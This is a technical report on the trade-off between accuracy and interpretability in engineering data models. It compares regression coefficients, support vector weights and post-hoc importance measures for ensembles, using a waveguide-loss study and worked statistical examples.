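# Accuracy and interpretability in data-driven engineering models: when regression gives more usable feature importance than ensembles or deep networks

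## What does an engineer give up by choosing a transparent or an opaque model?

Engineers fit statistical models to tables of test, process and field data. Each row is a part, a batch or a test run. The columns hold the inputs, or features (a length, a furnace temperature, a material grade), and an outcome such as strength, fatigue life or power loss. Engineers use the fitted model to predict the outcome for a part not yet made. The model also helps them work out which inputs drive the outcome, and so what to change in the next design.

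Different models may suit the two purposes. A person can read a transparent model's fitted form and work out how the prediction changes with each input. An opaque model is too large or complicated to read this way, so an engineer can learn about its inputs only from a post-hoc explanation, which is computed from outside the model after training. Choosing a transparent model may mean giving up some accuracy, because the physics may not follow a form simple enough to read. With an opaque model, the engineer can't see the direction and size of each effect directly and has to rely on an explanation that can be wrong even when the predictions are right.

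Utama, Goh and colleagues (2025) faced a small version of this choice in *Analysis of Photonic Circuit Losses with Machine Learning Techniques*. They wanted to predict how much light silicon nitride waveguides lose, and to know what to fix. They measured the loss in 210 waveguides, which are channels that carry light across a chip, and recorded five inputs for each: its length, its width, whether the factory had polished the wafer, and the wavelength and polarisation of the light. They expressed the loss in decibels, a logarithmic unit in which a loss of 3 dB means that half the power has gone.

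### The models

Linear regression predicts the outcome as a weighted sum, y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …, using the weights that minimize the sum of squared errors. Each input's weight, called its coefficient, is the change in the predicted outcome when that input increases by one unit and the other inputs stay fixed.

A model that only adds up the separate effects of its inputs cannot represent a case where one input changes the effect of another. For example, an extra centimetre of waveguide loses far more light at a wavelength of 1550 nm than at 1600 nm. Utama and colleagues therefore added interaction terms, which are products of two or more inputs, and their typical error on unseen devices fell from 3.69 dB to 1.17 dB. These terms make the equation longer. Five inputs produce 31 terms besides the constant, and each further input roughly doubles that number.

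LASSO shortens the equation further by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which pushes the weak coefficients to exactly zero. On the waveguides, it kept about 20 terms. A cruder method predicted just as well with seven terms, chosen by ranking them all by p-value (a measure of how easily chance alone could produce a coefficient that large).

Support vector regression ignores errors below a set size. With a linear kernel, it produces another weighted sum of the inputs, as readable as any regression. With a nonlinear kernel, the prediction depends on how closely a new case resembles stored training cases. The support vector model for the waveguide stored about 88 of them and gives no coefficients for the five inputs.

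A decision tree splits the data by yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the guide is longer than 6 cm, and predicts the average outcome of the group a case falls into. Small trees are easy to read, but ensembles are not, because they combine many trees. A random forest grows each tree on a random resample of the data and averages their predictions, while boosting grows trees in sequence and fits each one to the errors left by the previous ones. Neural networks pass the inputs through layers of units, each of which takes a weighted sum and applies a non-linear function to it. The waveguide network had three layers of 64 units, with more than 8,000 adjustable weights for 210 devices.

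### Measuring the error

RMSE, the root mean square error, is the square root of the average squared difference between prediction and measurement, in the outcome's own units. R² is the share of the outcome's variance that the model predicts. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the summed squared errors to the summed squared deviations from the mean. When the data cover a wide range, R² can be high even if the errors are large. The plain linear regression on the waveguides had a seemingly good R² of 0.831, but its RMSE on the same data was 3.57 dB, more than a factor of two in optical power. RMSE is therefore the more useful measure to check first for an engineer who has to meet a tolerance.

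Neither figure means much on the data used for fitting, since a flexible model can nearly memorise them. The usual remedy is cross-validation. The analyst divides the rows at random into, say, ten parts, fits the model on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats until every part has been tested. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that for ordinary linear regression this estimates the average error of models fitted to other training sets from the same population, not the error of the particular model in hand, as most users assume. They also found that the usual error bars can be much too narrow, because every row is used for both training and testing, which makes the scores from different parts correlated.

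Nested cross-validation places one cross-validation loop inside another, and the name covers two procedures. Usually the inner loop chooses settings, such as the depth of a tree or the strength of the LASSO penalty, and the outer loop scores the result on data not used to choose them. Without this separation, the score is too optimistic; *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) credits Varma and Simon with confirming this in 2006. Bates and colleagues use nesting to get reliable error bars. Utama and colleagues followed their scheme and reported RMSEs, with 95% intervals, of 1.15 ± 0.18 dB for the seven-term regression and 1.27 ± 0.58 dB for the neural network.

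A random split also assumes that future cases will resemble the present rows as closely as those rows resemble each other, which is often false. In *Model validation in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) advise the analyst to decide first what will be new when the model is used (a new measurement, a new patient, a new machine) and then to hold out whole units of that kind, a method called grouped cross-validation. Repeating a badly chosen split many times makes the score more stable, but the score still doesn't show how well the model will perform in use.

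A model's accuracy can fall sharply under conditions missing from its training data. Suleiman, Serpoosh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection*, re-examined a model that used pressure signals to distinguish sound pipes from pipes with one or two leaks. The model was 93.3% accurate when its training data included every flow condition in the test. When they held out each of the 15 flow conditions from training in turn, accuracy fell to 62.6%, and to 59.1% when they also removed the flow velocities from the inputs.

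The waveguide data may have a mild form of the same problem. Utama and colleagues measured two identical devices for each combination of inputs, so with ordinary random folds, a test device's twin would be in the training data about nine times in ten. The errors would then measure how well the models predict another copy of a known design, which is easier than predicting a new one. This should favour the models that memorise best, so it probably does not explain why regression came out ahead.

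### What "interpretable" can mean

People who call regression interpretable and neural networks uninterpretable seldom define interpretability. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found no agreed meaning in the literature and separated three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation from its inputs and parameters in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and step makes sense by itself. Algorithmic transparency concerns the fitting procedure. Training a linear model can be proven to reach a unique solution, but nobody can guarantee this in advance for deep networks.

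The seven-term waveguide equation does well on all three. Anyone can work out its predictions on paper. For a narrow, unpolished guide 5 cm long, with light at 1550 nm in the baseline polarisation, the constant is 4.3 dB and each centimetre adds 3.44 dB, so the predicted loss is 21.5 dB. At 1600 nm, each centimetre adds 2.34 dB less, so the predicted loss is 9.8 dB.

Suppose a linear model predicts the life of a bearing from 400 inputs computed from a vibration signal, namely the energies in frequency bands, their ratios and their squares. The model is still a linear regression, but it is no longer simulatable, because nobody can hold 400 terms in mind. It is no longer decomposable either, because "with the other inputs held fixed" has no physical meaning when one input is the square of another. Only algorithmic transparency is left, and that is of little help to a bearing designer. Lipton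 adds that linear models often need heavily engineered inputs of this sort to match a network working on nearly raw data. In such cases, an engineer who insists on a linear model may lose the readability that motivated the choice.

Lipton treats post-hoc explanation as separate from transparency because it can give useful information about a model without showing how the model works. Allen, Gan and Zheng (2023) point out in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* that coefficients, though easy to read, give an accurate picture of importance only if the true relationship is linear or nearly so. They add that a post-hoc explanation works only if the model captures the process that generated the data and the explanation captures the model.

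### Where the trade-off claim comes from

The claim that accuracy and interpretability conflict predates today's deep networks. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, Breiman (2001) described two approaches to data analysis. The first assumes a form for the process behind the data, such as a linear regression, and estimates its parameters. Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians took this approach. The second treats the process as unknown and judges any algorithm by how well it predicts new cases. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and gave random forests, his preferred method, an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction.

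Breiman had practical reasons for preferring algorithmic models. As a consultant in the 1970s, he tried to forecast Los Angeles ozone levels from more than 450 weather variables, using large regressions with squared terms and interactions. The project failed because the forecasts produced too many false alarms. He also warned that conclusions drawn from a fitted model describe the model's mechanism, and may be wrong if the model imitates nature badly.

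He did not think, though, that analysts must choose between accuracy and understanding, because he saw the goal as accurate information and a model that predicts badly as a poor source of it. His main example was a set of 155 hepatitis patients with 19 variables. Logistic regression, the counterpart of linear regression for yes-or-no outcomes, misclassified 17.4% of cases and gave most weight to variables 7 and 11. A random forest misclassified 12.3% and singled out variables 12 and 17.

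Breiman also ran a logistic regression on variable 12 alone, and its error was 15.7%, lower than with all 19 variables. So some of the full regression's error came from estimating 19 coefficients on 155 patients. A regression with fewer variables would have avoided this, although Breiman needed the forest to identify variable 12.

In 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, was preparing a programme on explainable AI. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, showed prospective bidders a chart of the trade-off, with learning techniques plotted by prediction accuracy and explainability. The slide is labelled "notional" and reports no measurements. Three years later Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, used the chart to illustrate what they still saw as an "inherent tension": the most accurate methods, such as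 deep learning, were often the least explainable, and the most explainable, such as decision trees, the least accurate. The chart was a reasonable starting point for a programme concerned with images, video and autonomous vehicles, where deep networks were much more accurate than other methods.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, called the necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. Her claim is strongest for structured data whose features are meaningful to the people who work with them, which includes most engineering tables. She objected that the DARPA chart of this trade-off had no data behind it and no units on its axes, and questioned whether it was fair to compare a decision tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018.

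Rudin argues that a readable model helps an analyst improve the data because it makes oddities easier to see. In practice, an analyst fits a model, sees something odd, corrects the data or builds a better input, and fits again. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from records that included free-text trouble tickets and cable accounts going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved performance much more, and the most accurate predictors in the end were sparse models with meaningful inputs.

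Rudin concedes that readable models require domain expertise and sometimes hard computation, and that a black box is much easier to fit when the data are clean and complete. Her evidence also has limits for engineering design, because it comes mostly from classification problems, such as predicting whether a person will be arrested again, and from projects she worked on herself. A simple model may have more difficulty predicting a continuous quantity whose response to temperature or load is strongly nonlinear.

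The argument has since come to rely more on measurement. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), for example, a black-box model scored 0.917 and a readable additive model scored 0.900, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Engineers who want a transparent model are also no longer limited to straight-line regression. When *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 tables of data, the leading regression methods were additive models built by boosting and searches for compact formulas.

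Breiman and Rudin disagree less than their slogans suggest. Both judge a model by its predictions on new data, and Rudin accepts using opaque models to find out what accuracy is attainable. An engineer can sensibly respond to the dispute by fitting both kinds of model and measuring the gap in accuracy on the data at hand, since the size of that gap can't be inferred from a notional chart or from results on someone else's power grid.

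### Five tests of usable importance

Choosing between a transparent and an opaque model depends on both the accuracy gap and whether each model's importance figures are good enough to act on. Feature importance is a number meant to express how much a feature matters to a model or to its accuracy, and it can be correct but still useless to a designer. The five tests below are this report's own working criteria, not a published standard.

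1. The figure has a sign, so the engineer can tell whether raising the input raises or lowers the outcome.
2. It has a size in physical units, such as decibels per centimetre or megapascals per degree, which the engineer can set against the cost of the change.
3. It comes with a stated uncertainty.
4. It stays roughly the same when someone refits the model on a resample of the data or with a different random seed.
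5. It belongs to an input that somebody can actually change.

The polishing result in the waveguide study shows why direction and units matter. The random forest gave polishing an importance of 1.4%, a figure with no direction or unit. That ranked it fourth of the five inputs, and an engineer might well drop the step on that basis. The regression estimated the effect of polishing at −0.30 dB per centimetre. Polishing a 5 cm guide would therefore reduce loss by 1.5 dB, which could easily justify the cost. The two results are consistent, since the percentage is small because length and wavelength account for so much of the variation in this particular set of devices.

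An error bar alone is not enough for regression to pass the third test. Utama and colleagues give the effect of the wider guide as 0.4 dB with an uncertainty of 0.1, which looks firm. But the same term had a p-value of 0.45 in their ranking, so chance alone could easily have produced it. They used p-values only to rank terms, and they warn that stepwise selection, a common practice, overstates significance. Error bars computed after using the data to select terms deserve the same suspicion.

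The fifth test depends on the job as much as on the model. Wavelength had a very large effect, but the designers could not just move to 1600 nm because many applications need light near 1550 nm. They knew from earlier work that bonds between nitrogen and hydrogen in the material absorb light near 1520 nm and that heat can reduce this absorption. They baked some finished devices at 1050 °C for an hour, and the loss along the guide fell to about the level seen at 1600 nm, though the loss at the fibre joints rose slightly. They could also have identified wavelength from the forest, where it ranked second with 42%. The regression was more specific because its wavelength term was multiplied by length, so the extra loss built up along the guide and the material was the place to look.

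## How do regression and support vector models show which inputs matter?

A regression's coefficients measure the importance of its inputs, and they come with the fitted equation. An engineer can express them in physical units, in standard deviations, as percentages or as shares of the variance. Converting between these forms is easy when the inputs vary independently and much harder when they are correlated.

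### From a raw coefficient to a percentage effect

In an invented example, an engineer tests 60 heat-treated steel bars whose tempering temperature and carbon content vary independently. A regression estimates that strength falls by 0.5 MPa for each extra degree and rises by 8 MPa for each extra 0.01% of carbon. These raw coefficients don't show which input matters more, because their sizes depend on the units. The carbon coefficient would be 800 if it were expressed per 1% of carbon. Grömping (2015), in *Variable importance in regression models*, calls this dependence on units the main disadvantage of raw coefficients, though she notes that the political scientist Christopher Achen considered them the right measure wherever the inputs have a natural scale.

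The standardised coefficient, b·s_x/s_y, removes the units by multiplying the raw coefficient by the input's standard deviation and dividing by the outcome's. If the standard deviations across bars are 40 °C for temperature, 0.01% for carbon and 25 MPa for strength, the standardised coefficients are −0.8 for temperature and 0.32 for carbon, so temperature looks two and a half times as important.

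However, standardised coefficients depend on how much each input happened to vary. Suppose the plant buys a better furnace controller and temperature varies by only 10 °C. Each degree still lowers strength by 0.5 MPa, but strength now varies by only 15.8 MPa, and the standardised coefficients become −0.32 for temperature and 0.51 for carbon, which reverses their ranking. Anyone who reports standardised coefficients should therefore also report the spread of each input, and a designer who wants to know what a change will do should use the raw coefficients.

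Every coefficient is an estimate, and its standard error measures how much it would vary from one set of bars to another. With independent inputs, the standard error is roughly σ/(s_x√n), where σ is the typical size of the scatter the model doesn't explain and n is the number of bars. For temperature this gives 0.04, so a 95% confidence interval, about two standard errors either side of the coefficient, runs from −0.58 to −0.42 MPa per degree. With the better controller the interval would run from −0.83 to −0.17, because temperature would vary less and its effect would be harder to estimate.

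Some analysts rank inputs by t-value (the coefficient divided by its standard error) or by p-value. Grömping points out that this gives the same ranking as the drop in R² when each input is removed from the model. The ranking is reasonable for prediction, but a t-value grows with the number of observations, so a trivial effect can have a very large one. The confidence interval is more useful for deciding whether an effect is large enough to matter.

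In many engineering problems the effects of the inputs multiply rather than add, so it makes sense to fit the logarithm of the outcome. If ln y rises by b for each one-unit increase in an input, y changes by 100(eᵇ − 1)%. A coefficient of 0.20 therefore means a 22% increase, and an interval of 0.05 to 0.35 around it becomes 5% to 42%, which is not symmetric about 22%. If the input is also in logarithms, the coefficient is approximately the percentage change in the outcome for a 1% change in the input. In metal fatigue, the standard example, a coefficient of −5 for log life against log stress means that cutting the stress by 10% multiplies the life by 0.9⁻⁵, a 69% increase.

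Decibels are already logarithmic, so the waveguide coefficients convert in the same way. At a loss of 3.44 dB per centimetre, each centimetre removes 55% of the light that reaches it, and the 1.5 dB saved by polishing increases the light output by 41%.

### Shares of the variance when inputs are independent

Variances of independent quantities add, so for a linear model with independent inputs, the variance of the outcome is b₁²s₁² + b₂²s₂² + … + σ². Dividing by this total turns every term except σ² into a squared standardised coefficient, and these squares add up to R². In the steel example, temperature accounts for 0.64 of the variance and carbon for 0.10, so R² is 0.74.

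Engineers who analyse simulations call these shares Sobol' indices. *Uncertainty ranking*, a manual page for the uncertainty-analysis library OpenTURNS, equates the two for linear models but warns that standardised coefficients are not a valid importance measure when the inputs are dependent. An experimenter who chooses the inputs can avoid this problem. *Characterizing and comparing external measures for the assessment of cluster analysis* (2021) uses the squared coefficients because its inputs were perfectly uncorrelated by design, which makes the more elaborate methods roughly equivalent.

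SHAP values, which divide a single prediction among the inputs by a rule from cooperative game theory, are also simple in this setting. The rule adds the inputs to the model one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in the prediction that each input brings. Until an input is added, the model uses its average value. In a linear model with independent inputs, adding input j changes the prediction by b_j(x_j − mean of x_j) whichever inputs were added earlier, so this change is the input's SHAP value. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced SHAP, states the result as a corollary, and *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) has a short proof.

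A bar tempered 30 °C above the average thus has a SHAP value of −15 MPa for temperature. Across all the bars, these values have a variance of 0.5² × 40² = 400, which is temperature's contribution to the variance of strength. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) derives that contribution, b²s², directly. So for this kind of model, an engineer can work out everything in a SHAP plot from the coefficients and the data.

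### Interactions make an effect conditional

With an interaction term, the equation for two inputs becomes y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₁₂x₁x₂. Raising x₁ by one unit changes the prediction by b₁ + b₁₂x₂, which depends on the value of x₂. In the waveguide equation, for instance, the effect of length must be reported separately for each wavelength.

The coefficient b₁ is the effect of x₁ when x₂ is zero, and zero may be an arbitrary baseline or a physically impossible value. If the waveguide analysts had chosen 1600 nm as their baseline, the length coefficient would have been 1.10 dB per centimetre instead of 3.44, but the predictions would have been the same. If they had entered the wavelength in nanometres, the coefficient would have been the effect of length at a wavelength of zero. Analysts therefore often subtract each input's mean before multiplying, so that b₁ is the effect of x₁ when x₂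 is at its mean. This also makes the product less correlated with the inputs that form it.

The uncertainty of the effect also depends on x₂. The variance of the effect at a given x₂ is Var(b₁) + 2x₂Cov(b₁, b₁₂) + x₂²Var(b₁₂), so the standard error reported for b₁ applies only at x₂ = 0. A short table of the effect and its interval at a few realistic values of x₂ is usually the least misleading summary.

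Methods that give each input a single share of the credit must divide the effect of any interaction between those inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the example of y = x₁x₂ at the point where both inputs equal 1. Compared with a starting point where both are 0, each input gets half the credit. If x₁ is already 1 at the starting point and x₂ is 0, x₂ gets all of it. Both results are correct for their starting points, so a designer needs to know which starting point was used.

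### Only some support vector models have weights

Lists of interpretable models often include "support vector machines" without naming the kernel, and the kernel decides the matter. A fitted support vector regression (SVR) has the form

f(x) = b + Σ aᵢK(xᵢ, x),

where the sum runs over the stored training cases xᵢ, the aᵢ are fitted numbers and the kernel K measures how similar a new case is to a stored one.

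With a linear kernel, K(xᵢ, x) is the sum of the products of the two cases' inputs. The model then simplifies to b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where each weight w_j is the sum of aᵢx_ij over the stored cases. Once the weights are computed, an engineer can discard the stored cases. A linear support vector machine (SVM) that sorts cases into two classes has the same form, but its weighted sum is a score whose sign decides the class. Each weight shows which class a higher input value favors, but does not measure an effect in physical units such as megapascals or decibels.

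The usual nonlinear choice is the radial kernel, K(xᵢ, x) = exp(−γ‖xᵢ − x‖²), which falls from 1 towards 0 as the two cases move apart. With this kernel, the sum doesn't collapse into one weight per input. The slope of the prediction with respect to input j is Σ aᵢ·2γ(x_ij − x_j)K(xᵢ, x), which varies from point to point and may change sign. An engineer therefore needs a post-hoc explanation to see which inputs matter, just as with a random forest. The radial kernel is also the default in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, so if a paper reports "SVR" without naming the kernel, the model is probably opaque. A quadratic kernel falls between the linear and radial kernels in interpretability, since it expands into coefficients for the inputs, their squares and their products, though there may be too many to read.

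Linear SVR weights differ slightly from regression coefficients. The fit penalises the sum of the squared weights, which pulls them towards zero by an amount that depends on the inputs' units. Analysts therefore normally standardise the inputs first, and must then divide each weight by its input's standard deviation to get back to physical units. Standard software also reports no standard errors for the weights, but an analyst can estimate them with the bootstrap, by refitting the model on many random resamples of the rows and recording how much each weight varies.

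### Correlated inputs

Most plant and field data contain inputs that move together. Suppose operators of a moulding machine tend to raise temperature and pressure at the same time, and the true effect of raising either by one standard deviation is a 0.3 increase in strength. With n = 100 runs and a noise standard deviation of σ = 1, the standard error of either coefficient is σ/√(n(1 − r²)), where r is the correlation between the two inputs.

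When temperature and pressure are uncorrelated, the standard error is 0.10 and the regression coefficients almost never have the wrong sign. At r = 0.95, the standard error is 0.32, which is larger than the effect, and about one fit in six gives temperature a negative coefficient. The same is true of pressure, so about a third of all fits have one sign wrong. An engineer who acted on such a fit would lower a setting that should be raised.

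The regression can estimate the separate effect of temperature only from runs in which temperature differs from the value predicted by pressure. At a correlation of 0.95, only about 10% of the temperature variance is independent of pressure. The data still show clearly what happens when both inputs rise together, since the sum of the two coefficients is 0.6 with a standard error of 0.10. They can't show how to divide the 0.6 between the inputs, because the difference between the two coefficients has a standard error of 0.63.

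The usual measure of this problem is the variance inflation factor, VIF = 1/(1 − R_j²), where R_j² is the R² from regressing input j on all the other inputs. Here the VIF is 10.3, so the variance of each coefficient is 10.3 times what it would be with uncorrelated inputs, and it would take about 1,030 runs to bring the standard error back to 0.10. The VIF also detects an input that is nearly a combination of several others, which a table of pairwise correlations can miss. Analysts often treat a VIF above 5 or 10 as a warning, but with 10,000 runs the standard error here would be only 0.03, and the correlation between inputs would do little harm.

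The simplest remedy is to report the combined effect of the correlated inputs. "Raising temperature and pressure together by one standard deviation adds 0.6 ± 0.2" is true, precise and enough for a designer who can change both. A designer who needs to change only one has to collect new runs in which temperature and pressure vary separately, because reanalysing the existing data can't separate their effects.

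However, a coefficient with a surprising sign can be correct, in which case more data would not reverse it. *The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy example in which a regression predicts a child's age from standardised height and weight, which have a correlation of 0.9. The coefficients are 2.12 for height and −0.94 for weight. If weight were the only input, its coefficient would be about +0.97, because older children are generally heavier. It is negative when height is included because, among children of the same height, the heavier ones tend to be younger.

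### Dividing credit that inputs share

Squared standardised coefficients no longer add up to R² when inputs are correlated. In the moulding example they sum to 0.13, half the R² of 0.26. In the example of the children's ages they sum to 2.6, although R² cannot exceed 1.

Other measures divide the credit differently. The following table applies four of them to the moulding model, using the true coefficients.

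| Measure | Temperature | Pressure | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared standardised coefficient | 6.7% | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| Drop in R² when the input is removed | 0.65% | 0.65% | 1.3% |
| Gain in R² when temperature enters first | 25.3% | 0.65% | 26.0% |
| Gain in R², averaged over both orders | 13.0% | 13.0% | 26.0% |

The second row would make both inputs look useless, because each can replace the other. According to *Feature Importance* (2023), the loss from leaving an input out of a linear model is its squared coefficient times the part of its variance that the other inputs can't predict. The third row depends entirely on the order in which the analyst entered the inputs. Grömping warns that the standard `anova` function in the statistical language R produces this kind of decomposition.

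The last row is the LMG measure, named after Lindeman, Merenda and Gold. Like SHAP, it averages over the orders in which inputs can be added, but it divides up R² instead of a prediction. The shares always add up to R² and are never negative, but computing them for d inputs takes 2ᵈ − 1 regressions. A faster method by Johnson gives exactly the same shares for two inputs and usually similar ones for more. Behavioural researchers call the two measures "general dominance" and "relative weight" respectively, and *Variable Selection Using Relative Importance Rankings* (2025) notes that some authors caution against using them to choose which inputs to keep.

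Clouvel, Iooss and Chabridon (2025), in *Importance measures with dependent inputs*, used Johnson's version at the French electricity company EDF to find which of 25 fuel assemblies drive the neutron flux that ages a reactor vessel. The squared standardised coefficients picked out three assemblies but accounted for only 75% of the output variance. Johnson's measure gave more importance to assemblies whose power was correlated with those three. This is partly because EDF measures the power of some assemblies and reconstructs the rest from those measurements, so an assembly can gain importance when its power is calculated from an influential neighbour's.

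LMG can credit an input whose coefficient is zero. Conditional SHAP values, which fill in a missing input from its correlation with the known ones, can do the same. In one simulation in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), an input that the linear model did not use received as much credit as the correlated input that it did use. An alternative scheme divides the shared part in proportion to what each input contributes alone, so an input with no effect of its own receives nothing.

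Clouvel and colleagues compared the nonlinear counterparts of the two schemes on an optical filter with 13 layers, whose manufacturing errors had a correlation of 0.95. Averaging over orders gave every layer between 5.8% and 10.9% of the importance. The proportional scheme gave the fifth and ninth layers 21.5% and 23.4%, and seven others less than 5% each. A model without those seven predicted 98.8% of the variance, compared with 99.5% for a model with all 13. The proportional shares would have been much more helpful to an engineer deciding which tolerances to tighten.

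Nobody has settled which division is right. Grömping concludes that all these measures have "a heuristic touch" and lack a convincing theoretical basis. She recommends some of them only for a crude assessment when there is no good theory of the subject. Engineers usually have some theory, so a coefficient for the group in physical units will often be better to report.

### Inputs that only cancel noise

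A strain gauge glued to a loaded beam measures the strain from the load plus some drift as the temperature changes. Engineers often glue a second gauge to an unloaded piece of the same metal, where it measures only the drift. If the first reading is s + d and the second is d, the best estimate of the load strain s is the first minus the second. A regression of s on the two readings will give them weights of exactly 1 and −1.

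The two weights are equally large, although the second gauge is unrelated to the load. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) used the same calculation, with a heartbeat in place of the drift, to warn brain researchers against reading a large weight as a sign that the brain signal is present at that sensor. In their second example, the first sensor had a correlation of 0.83 with the experimental condition and the second had 0.04, yet the best linear classifier gave the second sensor twice the weight of the first. The weighted combination had a correlation of 0.92, so the weights were good for prediction. Haufe and colleagues add that the sign of a weight is no safer to interpret than its size.

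Their remedy is to compute an "activation pattern", the covariance of each input with the model's prediction. For the two gauges, the pattern is correctly 1 and 0. For ordinary least squares, it amounts to the covariance of each input with the outcome, taken one input at a time. It therefore doesn't hold the other inputs fixed, as a coefficient does, and that is what makes a coefficient useful in design. *Frame-invariant topological representations of trabecular bone microarchitecture for strength prediction* (2025) applies the method to a model of bone strength and cautions that the pattern is neither a causal effect nor the rate at which strength changes with the geometry.

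The difficulty remains with other importance measures and more flexible models. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived exact results for a two-input problem. Permutation importance (the rise in error when one input's values are shuffled) and partial dependence plots (the average prediction plotted against one input) both assign importance to the suppressor whenever the noise in the two inputs is correlated. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, found the same fault in three common post-hoc methods on a nonlinear problem. LASSO doesn't prevent it either. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) points out that the best prediction may require the suppressor, in which case a sparse model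 will keep it.

Whether this counts as an error depends on what "important" means. Wilming and colleagues call an input important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome, and by that definition the weight on the second gauge is a false positive. But an engineer who removed the gauge as unimportant would bring the drift back. A single importance figure can't show both that the gauge corrects the measurement and that it is unrelated to the load.

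Suppressors are mainly a problem for models that work backwards from sensor readings to the state that produced them, as in leak detection or bearing monitoring. Haufe and colleagues contrast these with forward models, which run from cause to data, and consider the parameters of forward models interpretable. A regression of strength on furnace settings is a forward model, so a setting is less likely to have a large coefficient because it cancels noise in another input. Coefficients need more careful interpretation when a table mixes settings with readings, as many process logs do.

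### Missing inputs and selected inputs

Dropping one of two correlated inputs biases the coefficient of the other. In the moulding example, a regression on temperature alone gives a coefficient of 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.585, because it now includes the effect of the pressure that usually accompanies temperature. The standard error falls to 0.10 and the VIF to 1, which suggests a reliable estimate, but the 95% interval, roughly 0.38 to 0.79, excludes the true value of 0.3. In general, leaving out an input adds to each remaining coefficient the missing input's own coefficient times the slope that links the two. The same bias arises, without warning, when nobody recorded the missing input.

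LASSO drops inputs automatically, but when two inputs are correlated, its choice between them can be nearly random. Its penalty depends only on the sum of the absolute coefficients, so the penalty is the same whether one input gets 0.6 or both get 0.3, and small random variations in the data determine the split. With a mild penalty that cuts the sum from 0.6 to about 0.5, LASSO would set one of the two moulding coefficients to exactly zero in roughly 44% of samples, and temperature and pressure are equally likely to be dropped. If pressure is dropped, a reader who sees only the final equation may conclude that it has no effect.

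The same thing happens on real data. In *Sparse network-based models for patient classification using fMRI*, which used a sparse linear classifier on brain scans, each cross-validation fold produced a slightly different set of zero weights. Ridge regression penalises the squared coefficients instead, so splitting the effect evenly between both inputs incurs a smaller penalty than splitting it unevenly. The resulting model keeps both inputs, which makes it less simple but closer to what the data support.

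Selecting inputs also makes their p-values unreliable, as the waveguide analysts warned. An ordinary p-value assumes that the analyst chose the inputs before seeing the data. If an analyst tries 20 inputs that have no effect, the chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the final model shows only that input, readers can mistake it for one with a real effect.

Selecting inputs by p-value makes their estimated coefficients too large. If inputs are kept only when the p-value is below 0.05, an input with a true standardised coefficient of 0.1 and a standard error of 0.1 is kept about one time in six. This happens when chance has made the estimate much too high, so the estimates that are kept average about 0.25. A designer who relied on them would expect two and a half times the real benefit. One remedy is to choose the inputs on half of the data and estimate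 their coefficients on the other half. This gives valid confidence intervals, but they are about 1.4 times as wide as intervals from the full data.

### Checking for these failures

Most of these weaknesses in regression have well-known checks that standard software runs in seconds. Iooss's *VIM* documents an R function that returns the variance inflation factors, the squared standardised coefficients and the LMG shares together, with bootstrap intervals. If the squared coefficients don't add up to R², the inputs are correlated enough to matter. If a coefficient changes sign in a sizeable share of the bootstrap refits, its sign is too unstable to justify a design change. Repeating the LASSO selection on the same resamples shows which inputs it keeps every time and which it swaps. Allen and colleagues recommend stability checks and data splitting for findings from any interpretable model.

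To look for suppressors, an analyst can compare each coefficient with the input's simple correlation with the outcome. If a coefficient is large but the correlation is near zero or has the opposite sign, the coefficient needs a physical explanation before anyone acts on it. Plots of the errors against each input show curvature that the straight line missed, and plots against the date, machine or batch, if these were recorded, can point to an omitted variable. Calculations on the existing data cannot account for a variable that nobody recorded, so the engineer has to set the inputs deliberately, in random order, and measure again.

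## How is importance computed for ensembles and deep networks, and how reliable is it?

Random forests, boosted ensembles and deep networks have no regression coefficients, so the importance of each input has to be computed in a separate step. The usual methods add up the improvement from a tree's splits on each input, shuffle an input and measure how much accuracy drops, divide credit for each prediction among the inputs, or take the slope of a network's output with respect to each input. These methods measure different things, so they can rank the same model's inputs differently.

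### Impurity reduction in trees

When a tree-growing algorithm splits a group of rows in two, it picks the input and cutpoint that reduce the variance of the outcome most. An input's impurity importance is the total reduction from the splits that use it, with each split weighted by the share of rows it divides, averaged over the trees. Software usually rescales the importances to add up to 100%. Calculating them takes almost no extra computation, since the algorithm has already computed every reduction while growing the trees.

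Impurity importance favours inputs with many distinct values. *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2007) demonstrated this with five inputs unrelated to the outcome: one continuous, and four with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. A sound measure would have treated all five alike, but over 1,000 simulated datasets of 120 rows, impurity importance strongly favoured the continuous input and those with many categories. When the researchers made the two-category input the only informative one, it still didn't stand out.

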